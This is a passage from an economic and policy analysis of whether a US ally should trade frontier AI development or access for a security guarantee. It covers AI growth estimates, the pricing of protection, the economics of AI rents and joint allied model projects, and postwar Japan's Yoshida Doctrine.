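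| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | TFP gains nearly three times as large | about 0.45 points (GDP, allied regions) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, Japan and Italy | 15 to 50% of firms use AI in core work by 2034 | 0.2 to 0.8 points (labour productivity) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, Britain | 30 to 60% of firms do | 0.4 to 1.3 points (labour productivity) |
| Davidson's explosive growth | AI replaces people in most or all tasks | total growth above 30% |

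### What the productivity data show so far

In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect the use of AI (Lokmat Times, *AI boom yet to lift global productivity*, 2026). Labour productivity growth in the European Union rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025 (OECD, *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*, 2026), but one good year proves little about AI's effect because output per hour swings with the business cycle.

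The lack of a clear effect does not rule out a large one later. Cerutti and colleagues note that productivity slowed at first when factories moved from steam to electricity. Computers later accounted for 30 to 50% of labour productivity growth in advanced economies in the 1990s and early 2000s. A government that accepted a bargain today would therefore be giving up a gain that nobody has yet measured.

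### What forgoing would cost

An ally loses AI's full effect on growth only if it gives up AI altogether. Its loss, *d*, is the difference, in percentage points a year, between its growth with frontier models and its growth with whatever AI it can still use.

Cerutti and colleagues offer a rough guide to *d*. In one of their scenarios, export restrictions and shortages halve the TFP gains of emerging and low-income economies. This lowers their GDP gain after ten years by about 1 point, from around 3. The scenario does not change rich countries' access, but if an advanced ally lost between a third and a half of its 4.7% gain, *d* would be around 0.15 to 0.25.

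Delayed access to AI costs an ally less, and the loss stays constant as a share of output. If AI adds 1 point a year to output and an ally always runs seven months behind, its economy will be about 0.6% smaller than it would be without the delay, both this year and in twenty years. A promise only not to train frontier models costs least, since the loss falls mainly on would-be developers.

European allies might also have less to lose than the United States. A study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, summarised by Conversable Economist, found that American workers are more likely than European workers to use generative AI and spend a larger share of their working time on it. The study links the difference partly to how firms manage their staff. An ally that closed this gap would gain more from AI and so lose more by giving it up.

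### How to price a guarantee

Economists can estimate the value of protection from what the ally would pay without it. The ally would have to spend more on its own forces, and it might still face a greater risk of war. As a share of GDP each year, the guarantee is worth

*g* = *m* + *p* × *L*,

where *m* is the defence spending it saves, *p* is the amount by which it cuts the yearly chance of war, and *L* is the share of GDP that the war would destroy. An ally that doubts its protector should use a smaller *p*.

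Adding *m* and *p* × *L* can count the same protection twice. If the extra spending, *m*, would make the ally as safe as the guarantee does, no additional risk remains, so only *m* counts. Adding *p* × *L* makes sense only for an ally that could not buy equal safety alone, which is probably true of a non-nuclear country next to a nuclear-armed rival.

A saving of 3% of GDP is a plausible round number for *m*. Mark Rutte warned Europeans that defending themselves alone would take 10% of GDP instead of 5%, which implies a saving of 5 points. But a country that spends less on its army does not always have that much more to spend elsewhere. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) finds that an extra dollar of defence spending raises output by about a dollar on average, with wide variation. An ally with idle workers would therefore lose part of its saving through lower demand. Over decades,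 with the economy near full employment, defence does use people and materials that could have gone elsewhere.

The cost of war varies even more. The IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) finds that output in countries where the fighting takes place falls by about 3% at the outbreak and about 7% within five years, with losses persisting after a decade. But the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026) counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Small wars pull the average down, so 7% is a poor guide to the cost of an invasion by a major power. The estimate should also include the risk that an ally has to fight in its protector's wars, but this costs less because countries that fight abroad avoid large economic losses, according to Business Day's *Wars slash output and leave decade-long economic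 scars, IMF warns* (2026).

### A worked example

If a security guarantee saves an ally 3% of GDP a year, but the ally's promise to forgo frontier AI lowers its growth by *d* percentage points a year, then after *t* years its economy is roughly *d* × *t* per cent smaller than it would have been. The yearly loss therefore overtakes the saving after about 3/*d* years, which is 30 years if *d* is 0.1, 6 years if it is 0.5, 3 years if it is 1 and 1 year if it is 3.

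Now suppose that without the guarantee the ally would also face a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys half its GDP, or roughly a one-in-four chance over 30 years. If the country could rebuild within a year, the expected loss would be 1% of 50%, or 0.5% of GDP a year. The guarantee would then be worth 3.5% of GDP instead of 3%, and the ally would hold out only slightly longer.

If the damage from war is permanent, its expected cost grows over time. After ten years, there is a nearly 10% chance that a war has happened, and expected output is almost 5% lower. The risk therefore has about the same effect on expected output as cutting growth by half a percentage point a year. The table shows how many years it takes for the annual loss from forgoing AI to exceed the annual value of protection.

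| Growth lost a year (*d*) | Defence saving only | With war risk, damage repaired in a year | With war risk, damage lasts ten years | With war risk, damage never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 30 | 35 | 80 | never |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 7 | 16 | never |
| 1 point | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 points | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The IMF finds evidence that recoveries are slow and incomplete, so the two right-hand columns are more realistic than assuming instant repair. But they matter only if the ally fears a very destructive war. If the loss is the IMF's average of 7% instead of one half, the 1% risk costs 0.07% of GDP a year before any damage accumulates, and the guarantee is worth little more than the defence saving.

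In the year when the loss overtakes the saving, the ally is still better off overall because of its savings in earlier years. If we ignore war risk and count a dollar the same in every year, the total loss catches up with the total saving after twice as long, or 60, 12, 6 and 2 years. A government that cares mostly about the next decade might therefore accept a bargain at *d* = 0.5 that would make the country poorer over thirty years.

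The example also assumes that AI adds to growth indefinitely, but the task-based estimates cover only about ten years. If the boost ended then, the ally's loss would level off at 10 × *d*, and an ally that saved 3% of GDP a year would never fall behind as long as *d* was below 0.3.

### Whether survival has a price

Some would reject the whole exercise, arguing that it is a category mistake to treat national destruction as a loss of 50% of GDP. GDP can recover from a recession, but a conquered country may never regain its independence, and no amount of growth compensates the dead. If survival is worth more than any sum, a guarantee that protects it is always worth more than the income AI would have added.

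States have sometimes acted as though they believed this. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and he argues that such fears led states to accept international nuclear inspections they would otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. But the inspections did little to slow their economic growth, so this example shows that governments will give up some sovereignty for survival, but not how much income they would give up.

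A security guarantee reduces the risk of conquest but does not ensure survival, and governments put a price on risk whenever they set a defence budget. If a government chooses not to spend another 1% of GDP to cut the yearly chance of conquest by a tenth of a percentage point, it values avoiding conquest at less than ten years' GDP. At ten years' GDP, removing a 1% yearly risk would be worth 10% of GDP a year, and the defence saving would raise the guarantee's value to 13%. If growth were 1 percentage point a year lower, the annual income loss would exceed that value after a little over 13 years.

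Accepting a security guarantee in place of frontier AI could also threaten an ally's survival, because weaker AI could leave it less able to defend itself and the protector might not keep its promise. If both choices carry some risk of destruction, even an ally that places infinite value on survival has to compare the probabilities.

The objection is strongest when the danger is large and near. A country facing a one-in-three chance of a war that would destroy half its economy has an expected loss of about 17% of GDP in a single year, not counting deaths. Few governments in that position would refuse protection for the sake of future growth.

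### Growth estimates under which a guarantee is enough

Even if an ally gave up AI entirely, the defence saving alone would cover the lost income for about twenty years or longer at Acemoglu's figure or in the IMF's low case. In the IMF's high case, about 0.45 points, it would do so for six or seven years. After that, the guarantee would be worth keeping on these terms only to an ally that feared a devastating war.

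The upper part of the OECD's range, 0.8 to 1.3 points, is harder to cover. The saving would cover the loss for two to four years. To keep pace with the loss after that, the guarantee would have to remove a 1.6% to 2.6% yearly risk of a war that permanently halved the economy. No realistic guarantee would be enough if AI brought explosive growth. If the ally's economy grew by 3% a year instead of the 30% it would have reached with AI, the loss would pass 3% of GDP in about six weeks. For the guarantee to keep pace, the ally would have to believe that such a war was more likely than not every year without protection.

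Nobody knows which of these estimates is right. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) presents scenarios from modest to transformative, with very different growth in the 2030s. A guarantee is worth a fairly steady share of GDP, while the loss from forgoing AI may grow every year, so the length of the commitment matters as much as its terms. Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI run for five years and then come up for renewal. Over five years, a saving of 3% of GDP would cover the loss in every year if forgoing AI cut annual growth by up to 0.6 points, which includes both of the IMF's cases. Under an open-ended promise, the ally would bear all the risk that AI turns out to be worth more.

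## The difference between using frontier AI and building it

An ally that promised only not to train frontier models could still buy them, so it might lose very little income. That possibility is the most serious challenge to the argument's fourth step, that an ally loses income as well as security when it gives up frontier AI.

### Who keeps the gains from an invention

Inventors rarely keep much of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that they have kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in the American economy outside farming since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Total surplus is the value that innovations create for everyone beyond what they cost to supply.

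Nordhaus built this figure from two parts. One is the share of the gain that an innovator takes while the innovation is new, about 7%. Customers get the rest through lower prices and better products. The other is the speed at which even the 7% shrinks as rivals catch up. In a simple version of the calculation, the innovator's share fades at a rate λ a year and economists discount future gains at a rate ρ, so over the whole life of the innovation the innovator keeps

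7% × ρ / (ρ + λ).

This comes to 2.2% if profits fade at a little more than twice the discount rate, for example at 20% a year with a discount rate of 9%.

Nordhaus used the estimate to test the share prices of the late 1990s, when "new economy" firms gained about $6 trillion in value. He calculated that the rise would make sense if entrepreneurs kept 90% of the surplus from a burst of productivity growth in their sector. He estimated that the share they kept in the postwar decades was about a fortieth of that. A government that envies the valuations of American AI companies should consider this gap.

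Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same idea to the allies. A model creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, manual labour, expert know-how, trusted brands and relationships with suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If several laboratories also sell similar models and undercut each other, the owners of the factories and brands will keep much of the gain. Forethought therefore advises allies to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. It doesn't recommend that they build frontier models, since catching up looks very hard.

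In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment describes how this might work in a factory that makes robots. An American model proposes a better way to make a component, the factory tries it, sensors record the result, and the model uses the data to improve its next proposal. Leicht thinks a factory able to do this is almost as hard to build as the model. If so, good factories will be scarce, and their owners can charge for them.

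An invented example shows how much the size of the makers' share matters. Suppose AI raises output everywhere by 5%, and an ally produces 4% of world output, roughly Germany's share. Suppose also that the ally could have had a company with a tenth of the world market for frontier models, which is a generous assumption. The table compares the ally's gain as a user with its gain as the owner of that company, before research and training costs.

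| Share of AI's gains that model makers keep | Ally's gain from using AI | Ally's gain from owning the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 4.9% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP |
| 7% | 4.7% of GDP | 0.9% of GDP |
| 30% | 3.5% of GDP | 3.8% of GDP |

If AI makers keep the average share of the gains that Nordhaus estimated for innovators, using AI is worth about eighteen times as much as building it. The two are worth the same if makers keep about 29% of the gains.

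There is also a historical case for putting use first. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading new technology through the economy. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) conclude that middle powers should compete at fitting frontier AI into their governments and businesses, where they could even lead.

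According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of their work, Leicht and Ball leave open how a middle power can guarantee its access to imported models, and how it can support its citizens if AI moves income from wages to capital and from its own economy to the countries that build AI. An ally that promised not to build frontier AI would still have both problems.

### Rents, know-how and delay

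Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy and several decades, and frontier AI may be far from average. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, point out that a developer spends more than $100 million on training a model, while each additional customer costs little to serve. A large seller can spread the training cost over more customers, so a few companies tend to win such markets, and they can then spend their profits on the next model.

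Nobody yet knows how concentrated the AI market will become. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, a few firms already dominate chips and models, but cheap "good enough" AI might still take a substantial share of the market.

High rents from frontier AI would not automatically make building it worthwhile for an ally, because the rents may all go to the leaders. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, notes that Elon Musk's xAI now leases computing power to its competitor Anthropic and that Meta's laboratory is struggling, and concludes that there is little business case for being second best. An ally's company would therefore have to match the American leaders to earn much, and a country that could not produce such a company would give up few rents by promising not to build frontier AI.

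Forethought's optimism about factories has another weakness. Forethought counts the factories and skills located outside the United States, but the profits go to whoever owns them, and an American investor can buy a German factory. An ally that plans to make its living from using AI therefore has to keep ownership of the factories and other assets it combines with AI. In the interview, Leicht worries that outside investors understand better than the host countries how valuable such plants will become, so a family might gladly sell for a few billion dollars a business that would have secured its country a place in the AI economy for decades. He wants governments to screen these purchases.

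Know-how is harder to buy than software because researchers learn to build frontier models by working at laboratories that already do so. They take techniques with them when they change jobs. Leicht calls hiring such researchers "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become less effective as laboratories keep their teams apart. Laboratories also use their best models to write code and run experiments, which speeds up work on the next model. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

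An ally that stopped building frontier AI for five years could therefore not simply resume where it left off. A short treaty such as Finke's limits the losses from using less AI, because an ally can start using more as soon as the treaty lapses. It does much less to protect the ally's ability to build AI.

A country can benefit from an AI laboratory's know-how even when the profits go abroad. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, so DeepMind's profits belong to an American parent, but many of its researchers live in Britain, pay taxes there and move on to other British employers. If Britain promised not to train frontier models on its soil, it would immediately lose some of these benefits, regardless of who owns the laboratory.

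The earlier estimate of the cost of delayed access assumes that firms that get a model first gain no lasting advantage. Leicht accepts this for the near future, because a new material may take 24 months to go from discovery to the production line, and a few months' head start on the discovery then matters little. He thinks the assumption fails if factories become highly automated. The firms that get the model first could then patent more of what it finds, test products sooner and feed the results back into the model, so their lead would grow with every round.

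An ally can reduce this risk with access parity, a promise that its users get the same models on the same terms as users in the protector's home market. But the supplier can keep that promise only if the protector's government allows it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Because that government can withdraw the access, it is worth less to the ally than access the ally controls.

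### The frontier premium and four possible worlds

How much an ally loses without the best models depends on the frontier premium, meaning how much better those models are than free ones. If a free model does nearly as well, a laboratory can charge little for the best one and a protector gains little by withholding it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios for middle powers, based on the size of the premium and the speed of progress.

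The "Chokepoint World" scenario combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The leaders learn to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one), and the United States keeps its lead in chips. National security agencies then press to limit who may use the best systems. An ally that only buys models is badly exposed in this scenario, but building its own is also hardest there.

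The other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations. "Tiered Access" combines a large premium with slow progress. Some customers get better models than others, but those left out have more time to adjust. "Transform or Die" combines a small premium with fast progress. Nearly everyone can get powerful AI, and the countries that reorganise their firms and ministries around it pull ahead. "Adopt for Advantage" combines a small premium with slow progress. In these last two scenarios, an ally would lose very little by promising not to build frontier AI, because the gains come from use and the models are cheap.

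The two variables are partly linked. Winter-Levy points out that if better AI comes mainly from more computing power, progress may be fast and also favour the leading country. In addition, a rival that is always six months behind is further behind in ability when models improve quickly.

The best available measure of the premium is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. It had earlier measured a lag of three months. The four-month gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, but only for cyber capabilities.

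These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, by the developers of the WeirdML test, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If that applied to Epoch's index, the real lag would be closer to eight months.

If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, an ally could fall back on open models at little cost, and a protector that threatened to cut it off would have weak leverage. By the same arithmetic as for delayed access, a lag of four months would cost the ally about 0.3% of output, and a lag of eight months about 0.7%. If AI adds 10 points a year, the losses are roughly 3% and 7%.

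Open models may not stay this close, however. Epoch researchers found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Results like this give governments a reason to stop developers from releasing their strongest models, and Abecassis and colleagues expect such pressure. Leicht adds that followers have kept up partly by studying and distilling the leading models, which they cannot do if the leaders stop selling them openly. An ally that signed away its right to build because open models were four months behind could later find the gap much wider.

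### What the ally could have built

The cost of a promise not to build depends on what would have happened without it. Let *q* be the chance that an ally's frontier project succeeds, *R* what the resulting company would be worth, and *C* what the project costs. The ally gives up

*q* × *R* − *C*

if this is positive, and nothing if it is negative, since it would not have started the project anyway. To this one has to add whatever the ally would pay to have a model that no foreign government can switch off.

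For most single allies, *q* is close to zero. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In the October 2025 data they use, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries have 79,000 combined. They project from past trends that the cost of the most expensive single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. A laboratory does many training runs and experiments a year, so its budget is far larger than these figures. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that no single ally could keep up without something like a wartime economy.

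One ally acting alone gives up very little when it promises not to build frontier AI, but several allies may give up something valuable, because together they might have succeeded. A protector can approach each ally separately, offer each a little for an option that is nearly worthless to that ally alone, and end up with no rival project anywhere. An ally that wants a fair return for its promise would do better to bargain jointly with the others.

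### What a joint frontier model might cost

In June 2026, days after the cut-off, Leicht estimated that such a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years, which he calls a rough approximation. His main items add up as follows.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and secure data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to shield households, industry and host regions from the project's effects | 80 |
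| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up at American laboratories | 65 |
| Takeover of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The data centres would draw five to six gigawatts. Governments would pay most of the early costs, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and would own the company in return. Members could not withdraw their money early, which would discourage them from leaving. Leicht thinks such a project could deploy a frontier model within about two years if things went well.

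The $500 billion sum is large but affordable. Spread over four years, it is $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the combined GDP of the European Union, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. It is less clear that the project would pay for itself. If it had a one-in-five chance of success, the resulting company would have to be worth $2.5 trillion for investors to break even.

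Leicht himself doubts that it will happen. He imagines officials asking cautious finance ministries for $500 billion and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen." He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips get scarcer and the leaders move further ahead. For now he prefers to secure access and tie allied industry more closely to American AI.

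American opposition is the largest obstacle. The project would need American chips and, at the start, American coding agents, and Washington could block both. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold supplies that American chipmakers need, above all lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and memory chips if South Korea joins. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby Washington to keep selling. But Washington could also retaliate in other areas, through tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine, and he sees no AI policy that would prevent this.

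In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies to the essay by proposing a cheaper first step, in which the allies would pool their chokepoints, such as Dutch machines, Korean memory, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use them to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition fell apart, it would have lost far less than $500 billion, and if it held together, it could build its own model later. guywj concedes that ASML's monopoly has so far given Europe almost no leverage and has attracted more American pressure. He also suspects that AI may split into many specialised models, in which case a single giant project at the frontier would be a costly mistake.

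Another weakness of Leicht's pooled bet is that the allies would use their strongest bargaining tools to protect the project, so they could not use them to secure access if it failed.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, in a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, are more hopeful. They think a partnership of "bridge powers" could reach the frontier by pooling computers, researchers and data. Jupiter, a German supercomputer, has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Of the hundred most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could attract them with good salaries and a commitment to safe and publicly accountable AI. It would concentrate on promising new methods and on reliability, which banks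 and hospitals need, instead of matching American spending.

The five planned gigafactories would have somewhat more than 500,000 chips, far fewer than Leicht's estimate of 3 million. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as evidence that clever design can get close to the frontier for less. Leicht calls the well-known figures for DeepSeek's costs "wildly misleading" because they cover a final training run and leave out the experiments, the later training and the coding agents. He also says Mistral has not come near parity. New methods might change this, but he expects that American laboratories with more computing power would probably find them first.

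The figure of 87 researchers also overstates the available talent. It includes everyone born outside the two leading countries, even those who have spent their careers in California, and someone born in Canada may not be willing to move back. According to its own notes, the plan also assumes continued access to American chips.

The two proposals differ most over what a project that falls short would be worth. Abecassis and colleagues write that the investment "is not all-or-nothing", since even a partnership that fell short would leave behind datasets, infrastructure and trained people. Leicht thinks a project that stops short of the frontier is not worth pursuing as an answer to dependence. He argues that an ally needs its own model only if the United States stops selling its best ones, and that a model several months behind would not help in that case. This seems right about a model's value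 as insurance, but too strict about skills, which would help an ally adopt AI whatever happened at the frontier.

### What protection has to do with building

The American guarantee already discourages some allies from building frontier AI. Leicht thinks it unlikely that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a joint project, partly because they need American protection. In the earlier worked example, a country's share of the project might cost half a per cent of GDP a year, but if Washington withdrew its protection in response, the country might have to spend another 3% on defence. For such an ally, the guarantee could well be worth more than the option to build, though it would not be worth more than access to AI.

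In the interview, Leicht compares a national frontier model to an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to earn money. An ally would want its own model so that it could keep its economy and government running if Washington cut off its access to American ones. An American security guarantee does not replace this insurance, because it defends the ally against countries other than the United States. A promise of more troops would not make the supply of American models more secure.

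## Japan's trade of rearmament for growth under the Yoshida Doctrine

Postwar Japan is the most serious challenge to the fifth step of the argument, that a security guarantee supplies no income. Japan relied on American forces, kept its own small, and by 1970 had the world's third-largest economy. If protection caused much of that growth, a guarantee may be worth far more to an ally than the defence spending it saves.

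The policy is named after Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for about two-thirds of the Allied occupation after the Second World War. *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* (Sugita, 2016) gives the scholar Masataka Kosaka's definition, in which Japan relies on its alliance with the United States for security, keeps little capacity to defend itself, and puts the money it saves into growing as a trading nation.

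### How the bargain arose

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which General Douglas MacArthur's occupation staff drafted in 1946, renounces war and promises that Japan will never maintain armed forces. But the United States soon wanted Japan to rearm. When the Korean War began in June 1950, MacArthur's headquarters ordered Japan to create a police reserve of 75,000 men, and over the next few years Washington asked for at least 325,000 ground troops. According to Chai (1997), in *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine*, that was more than three times the number Yoshida eventually raised.

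On 29 January 1951 John Foster Dulles, the American envoy negotiating the treaty that would end the occupation, asked Yoshida how Japan would help to defend the free world. Yoshida replied that rearmament would weaken the economy and that militarism could return, according to the Japanese notes quoted by Nakashima (2016) in *Building the Japan-US Alliance, 1951–72*. Five days later his government still offered to create security forces of 50,000 on top of the existing police, a promise Sugita describes as somewhat nominal.

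Yoshida was more willing to offer bases. According to Finn's *Winners in Peace* (1992), his finance minister told an American official in May 1950 that if Washington hesitated to ask to keep troops in Japan after the occupation, Tokyo would find a way to make the offer itself. The two countries signed a security treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951, a few hours after the peace treaty. The security treaty let American forces stay, and even put down internal disturbances, without formally committing the United States to defend Japan. That commitment came only with the revised treaty of January 1960, according to Beckley, Horiuchi and Miller's *America's Role in the Making of Japan's Economic Miracle* (2018). Yoshida nonetheless said in a speech reprinted in *Remembering 1951* that the original pact protected "the unarmed and defenceless Japan".

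Yoshida told his colleague Kiichi Miyazawa, a future prime minister, that Article 9 gave Japan "the perfect reason" to resist American pressure. Chai argues that Yoshida could quite possibly have had the article revised. In a February 1952 poll, 47% of respondents favoured revising the constitution and 18% opposed it. For several years, the conservative parties together also held the two-thirds majority in the lower house needed for an amendment. Yoshida left the article alone, and his successors found it much harder to change.

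In 1976 Takeo Miki's cabinet added a ceiling by announcing that Japan would keep defence spending within 1% of gross national product (GNP). The ceiling had no legal force, but opposition parties defended it fiercely. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone wanted a stronger military, but in 1985 he had to settle for a plan that put official spending at 0.997% of GNP, although soldiers' pay rises would take the total above 1%. The ceiling came too late to explain Japan's economic boom, and defence spending was already low before it, at 1.3% of GNP in 1965 and 0.8% in 1970.

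### What each channel was worth

American protection saved Japan money on defence. Japan's other economic benefits came from separate American decisions, often made because of the alliance.

| Channel | What Japan received | Would a promise of defence alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending avoided | About 3 to 4.5% of GNP a year from 1965 to 1985, compared with the average of Britain, France and West Germany | Yes |
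| Korean War orders and later American military purchases | About $500 million a year until 1961 | No |
| Access to the American market | A rise of more than 150% in American purchases from 1958 to 1960 | No |
| Entry to GATT, the world trade agreement | Membership from September 1955, with 14 of the 32 members refusing Japan normal terms | No |
| Loans | A doubling of foreign lending to Japan in 1958 | No |
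| Technology licences | The right to use foreign inventions, for a fee | No |

The defence figures come from Chai's table of spending by country and agree with the round 3% of GDP that the earlier worked example used for the value of a guarantee. They depend on which countries Japan is compared with, since a Japan that felt as exposed as South Korea or Taiwan might have spent more than the European allies did.

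In the best-known estimate of how the saving affected growth, the economists Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky judged in 1976 that Japan's economy would have been 30% smaller if the country had paid for its own defence. Beckley and his co-authors note that Patrick and Rosovsky did not explain how they arrived at the figure.

A rough calculation suggests that Patrick and Rosovsky's estimate, that Japan's economy would have been 30% smaller after 18 years without its saving on defence, is too high. If Japan invested an extra 4% of GNP a year in factories and equipment instead of soldiers, and earned a generous 15% a year on it, output would grow about 0.6 percentage points a year faster. A 30% gap would require a difference of about 2 points a year, and so a return of around 50%. Patrick and Rosovsky may have assumed a much heavier defence burden. Even so, Taiwan and South Korea also grew quickly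 in those decades, and Taiwan spent 9% of GNP on defence in 1965.

American military orders during the Korean War brought Japanese output back to its pre-war level and paid for Japan's large trade deficit throughout the 1950s. They also caused inflation and shortages of raw materials, and the Japanese government complained in a 1953 white paper that the economy could not function without them. Japan earned this income from its protector because American forces were fighting a war nearby. A protector at peace, with few troops in the region, would buy little.

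The American market mattered for longer. In 1956 and 1957 Washington pressed Japan into "voluntary" limits on its exports, which the American ambassador compared to acting with a pistol pointed at one's head. From 1958, President Eisenhower resisted most of the American industries that demanded protection from Japanese goods. When makers of stainless-steel cutlery asked for higher tariffs, his administration instead persuaded Japan to accept a slightly lower export quota. Japan soon had its first trade surplus. Over the following decade the United States bought more than 30% of Japan's exports, a degree of dependence that Beckley and his co-authors compare to Bulgaria's on the Soviet Union.

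GATT membership gave Japan less than the United States might have hoped. Fourteen members refused Japan their normal tariff rates, and the other 18 prepared emergency measures in case Japanese goods threatened their industries. A protector that opens its own market to an ally cannot make other countries do the same.

Japan's access to foreign technology is hard to value. Historians usually count that technology among the main contributors to Japan's boom, and Beckley and his co-authors list transfers from the United States among the country's advantages. Japanese firms paid for their licences, so they gained what the technology earned them minus the fees. A protector that wants its ally to forgo frontier AI would have to restrict this kind of benefit.

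### How much of the boom the alliance explains

Beckley, Horiuchi and Miller tried to measure the combined effect of the alliance and Washington's economic measures. They built a "synthetic Japan", a weighted average of other countries whose income per head had closely followed Japan's until 1958, and compared the two over the next ten years. Austria made up 43% of it, South Korea 18%, Indonesia 16%, the Philippines 13%, Malaysia 9% and the United States about 1%. The comparison starts in 1958 because Japan and the United States began negotiating the new treaty that year, and Washington adopted most of its economic measures at about the same time.

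From 1958 to 1968 Japan's income per head grew by 9.3% a year, against 3.6% for synthetic Japan, and ended about two-thirds higher. In the same test on each of the 48 other countries, none diverged from its synthetic double after 1958 as sharply as Japan did, relative to how closely the two had matched before. Starting the comparison in 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, produced no such break. The war orders helped Japan recover, but they do not seem to have set off the boom.

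The difference of 5.7 points a year is probably too large to credit to the alliance. Japan's total output grew by 7.1% a year between 1945 and 1958 and by 9.5% a year from 1959 to 1970, an acceleration of between 2 and 3 points. The rest of the measured effect depends on the assumption that Japan would otherwise have slowed down as much as its synthetic double. That may be partly right, since a country rebuilding after a war can grow unusually fast for a while. But the weights do not account for investment, education or openness to trade, because figures for many countries start only in 1950. Unlike Indonesia and the Philippines, Japan had been a major industrial power before the war.

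The method shows when growth sped up but cannot establish why. In 1958 Japan also came out of a recession into an investment boom, and the governing Liberal Democratic Party won a solid majority. Unions and employers were beginning to settle their conflicts around then. Beckley and his co-authors argue that none of these can account for a decade of rapid growth, and that American money and policy helped bring about some of them. They also accept that Japan's own institutions and policies were necessary.

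Savings on defence cannot have caused much of the acceleration in Japan's growth. Defence spending fell by a fifth as a share of GDP between 1958 and 1960, but it was already low, so the fall freed well under 1% of GDP. Exports and loans changed far more in those years. If the alliance sped up growth, it probably did so mainly through the economic measures that accompanied military protection.

### A plan or an improvisation

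The political scientist Masashi Nishihara coined the term "Yoshida Doctrine" only in 1977, after Japan had become rich. Scholars have argued ever since over how far Yoshida planned the outcome. Sugita divides them into admirers, who praise Yoshida's foresight and pragmatism, and critics, who see naive judgements and secrecy. He places the American historian Kenneth Pyle among the admirers and the Japanese political scientist Yoshihide Soeya among the critics.

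Sugita thinks both camps overrate Yoshida's freedom of action. A defeated country could not have imposed such a policy on its occupier, and Japan kept its forces small because Washington let it. American officials wanted bases more than they wanted Japanese soldiers. Many of them did not trust a rearmed Japan, and they feared a poor Japan would drift towards the communist powers.

Yoshida's private remarks do not settle whether he meant light armament to last. Ridgway's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1952) records that in May 1952 Yoshida told the American commander he would send party members into the countryside to explain the communist threat, so that the people themselves would demand rearmament and a new constitution. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1952) records that in December Yoshida's envoy Jiro Shirasu asked Dulles for time, because rearming too soon might bring the Socialists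 to power. Taken literally, these remarks mean that Yoshida saw light armament as temporary. But he and Shirasu were speaking to people who were pressing Japan for troops, and polls already showed more support than opposition for the constitutional revision he claimed to be waiting for. It seems more likely that he was stalling.

Sugita's point matters more to the argument about guarantees than Yoshida's intentions do. Japan received good terms because the United States needed it and worried about losing it, so an ally whose loyalty nobody doubts would have less to bargain with.

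### What it cost in autonomy

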